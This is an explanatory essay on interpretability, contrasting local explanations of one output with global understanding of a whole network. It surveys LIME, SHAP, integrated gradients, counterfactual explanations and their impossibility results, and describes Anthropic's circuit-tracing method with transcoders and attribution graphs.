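# Explaining a single output and understanding a whole neural network

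## What a local explanation and a global understanding are

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, often millions or billions of them, by working through examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so people who build the network or are affected by its outputs want an account of it afterward. They might want either of two rather different accounts.

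When a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, a rejected applicant may ask why it refused their loan, while a regulator may ask how it treats applicants in general. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, use a similar example, with a hypothetical model that uses an applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio. The model refuses an applicant who has little debt but an income below its threshold. Income alone explains this refusal, since nearly anyone with the same income would get the same answer whatever their age. Income may explain much less about the model's decisions on other applicants, which can depend on income and debt together.

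Both questions can have a number for an answer. Write f(x) for the model's output on applicant x, and K for some subset of the input variables. The local relevance of K for x is the probability that a random applicant z, who matches x on K, gets the same output:

P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on K ]

The global relevance of K is the same probability when one also draws x at random. It is therefore the average local relevance over the input distribution, meaning the range of inputs the network meets and how often each kind occurs. Suppose that 30% of applicants fall below the income threshold and the model refuses them all, while at every higher income it approves the half with low debt ratios and refuses the rest. Income then has a local relevance of 1 for low earners and 0.5 for everyone else. Its global relevance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 1 for income and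 debt ratio together, so income alone is a poor guide to the model even though it perfectly explains a low earner's refusal.

A *local explanation* explains why a network gave one particular output on one particular input. *Global understanding* is knowledge of what a network computes across all its inputs and how it tends to behave. The EU's AI Act requires some of each. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 as a right to explanation for affected individuals. Article 14, quoted in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024), requires the overseers of a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations.

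Even a local explanation usually applies to some inputs besides the one it explains, and definitions differ on which. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation at an input x* as a simple model that approximates the network well inside a ball of some radius r around x*, and a global explanation as a simple model that does so over the whole region where people mean to use the network. In the loan example, the explanation instead applies to every applicant with the same income, however far apart they are in age.

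### What "global" can mean

Much of the work labelled "global" summarizes input-output behaviour. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input variable. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) that averaging can hide an effect completely. If more debt raised the score for half the applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the plot would be flat.

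A description of the internal mechanism is different because it covers which parts of the network do what and how they work together to produce the behaviour. For this reason, Kästner and Crook distinguish "global" from "holistic", which they reserve for an account of a trained model's entire functional structure. Partial dependence plots are classified as global in a standard textbook, but they fall far short of such an account. Kästner and Crook allow that an ideal global method could in principle provide one, but no existing method does.

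A *disposition* is what a network would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions have arisen. In the same way, a glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. The loan network's dispositions include how it would treat an application that leaves income blank, and what it would do in a year when half the applicants had just lost their jobs. A behavioural summary weights inputs by how often they occur, so rare conditions hardly affect it and absent ones do not affect it at all. Researchers can investigate a disposition by creating the conditions and observing the network, or by reasoning from its mechanism if they know it.

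An explanation can also cover more than one input but not all of them, and the labels for such explanations are loose. Carrillo and colleagues count an explanation of a group of nearby instances as local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) uses global methods to improve local attributions, which are scores for how much one input or internal part contributed to an output. *GnnXemplar* (2025), which covers networks that classify the nodes of a graph, uses "global" for an account of what all nodes of one class have in common, so each class gets its own explanation. For the bank, that would mean one account of refusals and another of approvals. Research on language models often studies a single task, such as completing one type of sentence, which also falls between one input and all of them.

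### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. It computes them in stages called *layers*. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of earlier activations and applies a simple function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

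A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. *Attention* layers carry information between tokens, and *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the numbers at each token separately. Finally, the model produces *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

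A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in a vision model. They warn that older machine-learning work uses "feature" to mean an attribute of the input data, such as income, which is better called an input variable.

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, and a unit that zeroes negative values removes the error. Interference becomes a problem when several features are active at once. Superposition also makes single neurons respond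 to unrelated things and creates interference weights, which are connections between features that serve no purpose in the network's task. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that, because of superposition, an explanation of what a neuron does on the inputs studied is not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

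A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out some computation. Ge and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had treated this sentence and the version with the first two names swapped as one task. Ge and colleagues found that the two circuits differed subtly at the level of features, so an account of "the task" already averaged over two mechanisms.

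The same paper uses "local" in a way that can mislead. Its local circuits are the ones that activate some intermediate feature, rather than running all the way to the logits. In one of them, an opening square bracket raises a feature that is active inside square brackets, and a closing bracket lowers it. That circuit occupies a small part of the network but may operate on any text with brackets in it. An attribution graph, which maps the influences among features on one prompt, can span the whole network but covers only that prompt.

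An explanation can be simplified by covering either fewer inputs or less of the model. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) hold that it is relatively easy to find a linear approximation of the full model near a single input, or of a few layers for inputs in general. They say it is impossible to find a faithful linear approximation of the full model for all inputs.

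### Why a traced case is less than an understood system

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) divides knowledge of a computer system into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. Creel argues that any of these can exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the corrupted data. Neural networks usually lack functional transparency. One can trace every neuron's response to an image in a small network and still not know why the network classifies images as it does.

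Creel's examples show that run transparency differs from local explanation. LIME is a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one input. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the grounds for a flu diagnosis. This explains a single output, but Creel counts it as partial functional transparency because it describes the part of the rule that mattered to this decision. It does not record the run, since the diagnostic system never builds a linear model of symptoms.

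She argues that transparency of individual predictions and transparency of the model are both worth having, but that "one cannot stand in for the other". If being able to follow one input through to its output were enough, a system would count as transparent even when the only path anyone could trace was the one to its error message. Requiring every path to be traceable doesn't solve the problem, because there are infinitely many possible inputs, and knowing that one has covered all the paths already requires a map of how the parts relate.

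Kästner and Crook reach a similar conclusion by considering safety. They describe research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy in which researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which someone needs an explanation, and match one to the other. They grant that this works for narrow purposes. For instance, a rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation which changes would have led to approval. But they object that each method picks up one kind of information, as an EEG measures the brain's electrical potentials but not its structure, and that the findings remain unconnected. Safety depends partly on how a network behaves on inputs nobody has tried, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They argue that anticipating this behavior requires knowing the network's functional organization.

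Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label as the relevant part of the image, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names, which makes the error easy to predict. The example is good evidence that examining a model's internals is useful, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because a tester who thought of sticking labels on fruit would have found the same fault.

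Their evidence that anyone can supply the understanding they call for is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's group traced a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters through five early layers and described in a few sentences how simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They then set the weights of an equivalent circuit by hand and got closely similar responses to the same images. Rebuilding a circuit is a demanding test of a claim about how it works, but the group did this for only one circuit in the early layers of one network.

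Kästner and Crook argue that even models with hundreds of billions of parameters can be understood, because patterns recur and a useful understanding need not cover every parameter. They concede that this work is resource-intensive and will not precisely predict a system's effects in particular social settings. In a survey a year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that most current research addresses only fragments and does not provide a holistic understanding. The gap that Kästner and Crook identify seems real, but their remedy is still mostly a research programme.

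### The assumption that the two ends meet

Many practitioners would see less of a gap between local explanation and global understanding. Carrillo and colleagues state the common view that one can approach global understanding by aggregating local knowledge, moving from single instances to groups of instances, then to modules and finally to the model. They call the reverse straightforward, since anyone who can interpret the whole model can explain any one prediction. This view is still current. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) states that most local approaches can be averaged to give insight into general behaviour. *SHARC* (2026), on models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, explains individual calculations because auditors require it, and leaves averaging them for later as a natural extension.

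In one sense, local explanations can be combined into a global one. The local relevance of a set of input variables, averaged over all applicants, is exactly the set's global relevance. But this average summarises the network's behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it, and has little bearing on conditions that the input distribution leaves out.

Günther and colleagues raise the deeper question of how much information a local explanation contains. Before seeing any output, one has a set of functions that the network might be computing. Its output on one input rules out the functions that disagree. On their definition, an explanation of that output is informative only if it leaves a set of candidates that is less complex as well as smaller. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly the ability of a set of functions to fit random noise. If one knows only that the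 function is differentiable, its gradient at a point is uninformative, because the slope there doesn't restrict how the function bends elsewhere.

Counterfactual explanations fail in the same way, and anchors and SHAP values do too for decision trees of unrestricted depth. Anchors are rules stating that a few input variables nearly determine the output, and SHAP values divide the output among the input variables by a rule from game theory. All of these become informative if the function is known to be simple, for example if the tree is shallow or the slopes and curvature are small. Gradient explanations can also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. The proofs cover tabular data and one explanation at a time, so they do not establish that a thousand explanations together would fail. They do suggest that anyone who aggregates explanations has to say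 what is already known about the function between the points explained.

The step from global understanding to local explanation works for models simple enough to read. Mucsányi and colleagues note that an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a sparse linear one, gives an understanding of the whole and can also explain particular decisions. For a large network, whether the step works depends on the kind of global knowledge one has. "This network mostly refuses people with high debt" may be true but is useless to an applicant it refused for low income. A complete account of the mechanism would help much more, because one could work the refused application through it, although it would not reveal a fault in that particular run, such as Creel's flipped bits. Nobody yet has such an account of a large network, so the step that Carrillo and colleagues call straightforward is still untried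 on large networks, where it would matter most.

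## Explaining one output by the inputs that mattered

When people lack a complete account of how a large network works, they usually explain one of its outputs by working out which parts of the input mattered. For a refused loan, they might score how much income, age and debt ratio each contributed to the refusal, or look for a change in these inputs that would have led to approval. Four well-known methods for doing this appeared in 2016 and 2017, and researchers were still arguing over such methods in 2026.

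All four methods need a *baseline* to compare the input with. An income of £20,000 can matter to a decision only in comparison with some other income, or with not knowing the income at all. Much of the difference between the methods comes from the baseline they use.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits its linear model around one input in five steps:

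1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K parts, by minimizing the weighted error

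Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy still has. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show which parts push the output up or down when one removes pieces of this particular input. The baseline is the same input with those pieces missing, meaning a text without the word or an image with a grey patch.

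LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image classifier, took about ten minutes.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, it is responding to the tone of the whole image, and removing patches will not reveal this. The network may also be so nonlinear near the input that no linear formula fits it well there. One can check for this by measuring the fitting error on the copies. Even a good fit is no evidence that the same words matter in other texts.

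One of the paper's examples shows how much more evidence a single explanation needs before it supports a general claim. Ribeiro's group trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This suggested a general fault, and a count over the training data supported the suspicion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

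The result also depends on how one removes parts of the input and on the width of the neighbourhood, which σ controls. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such settings as hidden mathematical choices and traces many disagreements between attribution methods to them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide what a team earns among its members. Several researchers had already applied them to predictions before 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017) then proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which brought six earlier methods, including LIME, under one definition.

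Let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the input variables in the set S. With d variables in all, the score of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the same as revealing the variables one at a time, noting how much the expected output moves when i's turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders. The question is how to divide the gap between this output and the average output among the input variables. The average output over some background set of inputs is the baseline.

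The loan network from the previous section refuses the 30% of applicants with low incomes and approves the half of the rest with low debt ratios. If half of the low earners also have low debt ratios, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Now consider an applicant with a low income and a low debt ratio, whom the network refuses. The expected output is 0.35 when neither input is known, 0.7 when only the debt ratio is known, and 0 when the income is known, with or without the debt ratio. Revealing the income therefore changes the expectation by −0.35 if it comes first and by −0.7 if it comes second, and its score is the average of the two, −0.525. Revealing the debt ratio changes the expectation by +0.35 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its score is +0.175. The two scores add up to −0.35, the difference between this refusal and the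 average output.

But the debt ratio made no difference to this applicant, because the network refuses everyone with an income this low. The debt ratio's positive score reflects how a low ratio helps the higher earners in the background set. If the bank used only approved applicants as the background, income would score −1 and the debt ratio 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but an applicant who saw only one set could not tell how much the choice of background had affected it.

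Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output (counting the baseline as one of the terms), a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this theorem. The theorem takes v as given, but more than one choice of v is reasonable. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among inputs that match on S, then often approximate it by filling in the other variables at random, as if they were independent of S. If older applicants tend to earn more, learning someone's age changes the expected output even for a network that uses income and ignores age. Age can then get a nonzero score under the definition but zero under the approximation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*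 (2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and therefore treats Shapley values as a family of definitions.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each variable added. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights, chosen to yield Shapley values. These weights are as large for copies with almost everything removed as for copies with almost nothing removed. SHAP therefore explains a single output without describing the network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the input, which LIME's weights are meant to capture.

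SHAP seems to be the most widely used of the four methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* calls Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the uses of SHAP ubiquitous, though neither remark is based on a survey of which methods people use. The second paper also reports critical flaws in the usual definition and proposes corrected scores. These keep Shapley's formula but replace v with a function based on a logical definition of explanation.

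### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple case where the gradient fails as a score of how much an input mattered. A network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the whole reason the output is not 0.

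Their remedy is to begin at a baseline input x′, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line is usually enough. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for image classifiers, and for text it sets the numbers that represent each token to zero. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. SHAP scores are also complete, with the average output in place of f(x′). Both methods therefore divide a change in output among the input's features, but integrated gradients measures the change from one chosen baseline.

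The choice of baseline can affect the result. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network relies heavily on that pixel being dark.

The route from baseline to input can also change the scores. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated gradients follows a straight line between these points, along which the first input is always the smaller, so it gives that input the full score of 1. Shapley values, which change one input at a time, give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Attribution methods often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation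 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Sundararajan's group argued for the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each showing that a different set of conditions singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods, and they still regard the method as state of the art. These proofs establish which conditions lead to the method, but not whether scores that meet those conditions help with a user's own question.

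### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with the people affected by decisions in mind. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. A bank can give this explanation without disclosing how its network works, and the applicant doesn't need to understand networks to use it.

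To find one, hold the network fixed and search for an input x′ that minimizes

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output one wants and d measures the distance from the actual input x. One repeats the search with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. The question is what smallest change would have produced a given different output. The actual input is the baseline here, and there is no need for a black image or an average applicant.

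Which change counts as smallest depends on d, as an example from Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average prediction. The first student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. For another student, the same distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. When they instead added up absolute changes, dividing each by how much that variable typically varies, the first student's counterfactual for the same network and prediction kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

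In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, so race had affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, and someone who saw only one of these might wrongly conclude that the network ignored race. Wachter's group warns against this inference and expects large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

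Counterfactuals are harder to use for images, because the nearest image with a different classification often looks the same to a person. Searching for that image is essentially how researchers build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals needed further research before anyone could rely on them for images. More recent work has not settled on one definition of a counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can satisfy all the conditions the paper considers, and that each compatible set of conditions leads to a different type of counterfactual.

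Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over scores because anyone with access to the network can check one by running the network on x′. But the check covers only that input. Approval at £45,000 does not guarantee approval at £46,000 unless we already know that more income never turns an approval into a rejection.

### What one attribution leaves open

A score can be correct by its own definition and still not answer a person's question. Suppose an applicant's income has a large positive score, and they want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot guarantee an answer to such questions. The theorem applies to methods whose scores are complete and linear. Linear means, roughly, that if a network's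 output is a sum of separate functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. Under any such method, networks that behave differently near an input can receive the same score there.

One input variable is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The slope of f is 1 everywhere, so its integrated-gradients score is 1. The slope of g is 3 − 4x, which averages 3 − 2 = 1 between 0 and 1, so g also gets a score of 1. Yet at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. If the input rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88, so two applicants with the same integrated-gradients score would need opposite advice about changing the input.

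A different baseline does not remove the problem. If SHAP uses a background spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is 1/2 for f and 5/6 for g, so their scores differ, at 1/2 and 1/6. But the function h(x) = 5x − 3x² − 1 also has an output of 1 at x = 1 and an average of 1/2, so it gets the same score as f even though it is falling at x = 1. Whatever the baseline, a sufficiently flexible function can rise or fall near the input and still get the same score, because its values elsewhere can compensate. The theorem requires only a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily meet that requirement.

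Anyone who sees only the score must treat f and g alike. If they answer "rising" with probability p when the score is 1, they are right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g. If they do better than random guessing on one function, they do worse on the other by the same amount, which is the sense in which these methods can fail to improve on random guessing. This worst case doesn't show that trained networks often resemble g, and in practice a high score may well be some evidence about the slope. But the score doesn't indicate which case applies.

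The theorem does not cover linear models, infinitesimal changes, or methods whose scores need not be complete, such as LIME and plain gradients. In a linear model, a variable's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the slope. This fits the result of Günther and colleagues that SHAP values become informative once one knows that the function is simple. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient at the input is the answer by definition.

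Despite that exemption, LIME in its original form would also give f and g the same coefficient, because with one input that is either present or absent, it uses only the outputs at 1 and 0. A version that sampled values close to 1 would distinguish them.

Bilodeau and colleagues, who also ran tests on eight datasets, recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the applicant, this means running the network again with a slightly higher income. They report that once the question is definite, repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The advice seems right for people who have a definite question. Testing a few values of one variable takes little compute, but the number of runs grows quickly when variables are combined. Ten variables with ten values each make ten billion inputs. The advice also gives little help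 to someone who does not yet know what to ask, and a rough ranking of inputs may still help them find a question worth testing.

### Rankings when inputs are correlated

All of this concerns one fixed network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers the effect of retraining the model. It is a preprint by self-described independent researchers and calls for more caution than Bilodeau's theorem, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It also wrongly describes that theorem as proving that an attribution method cannot be both complete and linear, although SHAP is both.

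Their central argument does not depend on this mistake. When two input variables carry much the same information, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. A ranking that reflects each model must differ between them, so keeping it the same means misdescribing one model or declaring a tie. No ranking can therefore be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, which in this paper means that it puts every variable in order. Caraker and colleagues report that they checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This guards against errors in the proofs, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold for real models, and some of their more detailed results assume a good deal about how particular kinds of model are built. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

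These are rankings of overall importance, such as the average size of a variable's SHAP scores over many inputs, so the result does not show that any single SHAP explanation is wrong. If a bank retrains its network and the main reason for refusals switches from income to debt ratio, each explanation may be correct for the network it describes. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models, which gives a steadier ranking. But an applicant wants to know about the network that refused them, and the average does not describe that network.

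## Tracing one output through the network's internal steps

Attribution scores and counterfactual explanations connect an output to its input but don't show the steps in between. A high score for income doesn't show whether the bank's network compared the income with the size of the loan or used it to guess the applicant's age. Finding out requires following the computation through the layers, and researchers have developed several ways to do this for language models.

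Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called circuit tracing in March 2025. Because of superposition, a list of the neurons active on a prompt would be almost unreadable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces outputs through a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original.

### The replacement model

The parts they imitate are the MLP layers. A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of units of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit is a candidate feature. In the *cross-layer* transcoder that Ameisen's group used, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The feature activations a at layer ℓ, and the imitation ŷ of that layer's MLP output, are

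a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E and D are matrices that training sets, and JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty

λ Σ tanh( c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ )

summed over the features i. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features, and λ sets the price of each. The fewer features are active at once, the better the chance that a person can say what each one stands for.

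Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

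The *replacement model* uses the transcoder's output in place of the MLP layers' output and keeps the original attention layers. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, Ameisen's group kept only those on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. Small errors also compound, because each layer of the replacement works from slightly wrong inputs.

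A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen's group correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the factors it uses to rescale its activations. They then hold these values constant in the corrected model. They also measure the gap between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add it back as an *error term*. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the original's output on this prompt exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also describes this method.

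The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match, so the match is no evidence that they reach the output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which approximates a function near one point. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at x = 10 they give 51 and 100. Similarly, the local replacement model may diverge from the network when someone changes the prompt or the activations, and nothing in the model shows how large a change that takes.

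### From features to a graph

With the attention patterns fixed and the MLP layers replaced, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (connection strength from s to t)

Part of the connection strength is the virtual weight, which measures how closely the directions that s writes to line up with the direction that t reads. The virtual weight is the same for every prompt, so researchers can study it without one, as Ameisen's group did for two-digit addition. The rest of the connection strength comes through the attention layers and depends on the prompt's attention patterns.

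The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If one source has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6. With no other sources, the total is 0.4, and the feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. A source inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, however strong its connection.

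Together, these edges make up the prompt's attribution graph. It runs from the input tokens through the active features to the logits, with the error terms as extra sources that have no inputs of their own. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen's group prune the graph. They ignore the edges' signs and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled edges, then

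B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the combined strength of the paths of every length between any two nodes. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 edges. Hundreds of nodes can still be left, so the researchers group features that seem to do the same job on this prompt, by hand, into *supernodes*.

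### An invented acronym

One graph shows how the research model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", completing the acronym of a fictitious organization. Three paths lead to "DAG", from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

On the word "Digital", three features are active that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters here and all three feed the same later features. Attention carries their effect to the end of the prompt, where they raise features that promote tokens starting with D. "Analytics" raises a feature for A as the second letter, and "Group" does the same for G. These features raise others that promote tokens starting with DA, and then a group that promotes "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym, and inside one that starts with N, also raise the logit for "DAG".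 Each word also has a direct edge to the logit.

An attribution over the input would probably have picked out the same three words. The graph also shows that the model handles the letters separately, by position, and then combines them. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that this word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with fixed attention cannot show.

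All of this describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen's group tested it on the original network. They took one supernode at a time, reversed the sign of its features' activations, and changed the original network's MLP outputs to match. Suppressing each word weakened the features for its letter. The features for DA weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph. Suppressing the feature for A in second place barely changed the output, and they needed an intervention five times as strong to see an effect. They attributed this partly to that supernode having only one feature, compared with six for D.

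These tests are somewhat easier to pass than they look. For each supernode, the researchers chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect on the output, and they kept the attention patterns fixed. They also note that an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it changes the quantities they used to calculate that edge. The real test is whether the predicted effects appear two or more steps away and in the output.

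An example from Lindsey and colleagues meets this standard better. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", along with a shortcut that bypasses them. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features that are active on a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the Texas features were only a by-product of reading "Dallas".

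### How well the graphs match the network

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the input tokens. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens or features. Their example graph, for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. About two fifths of the influence on "telephone" therefore begins in error terms that nobody can interpret.

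On the same sentence, a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gets almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37, probably because its paths are longer and can be lost at more points. Cross-layer features shorten the paths by merging steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders show a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph reduces the repeated Copenhagen steps to features in the first layer. If the reinforcement also happens in the original network, the cross-layer graph is simpler but less faithful to that network.

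Neither score tests whether the steps in the graph are real, so Ameisen's group switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the later features in the original network responded. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, where 1 means that both rank the effects in exactly the same order. So the graphs predict fairly well which effects are large and which are small.

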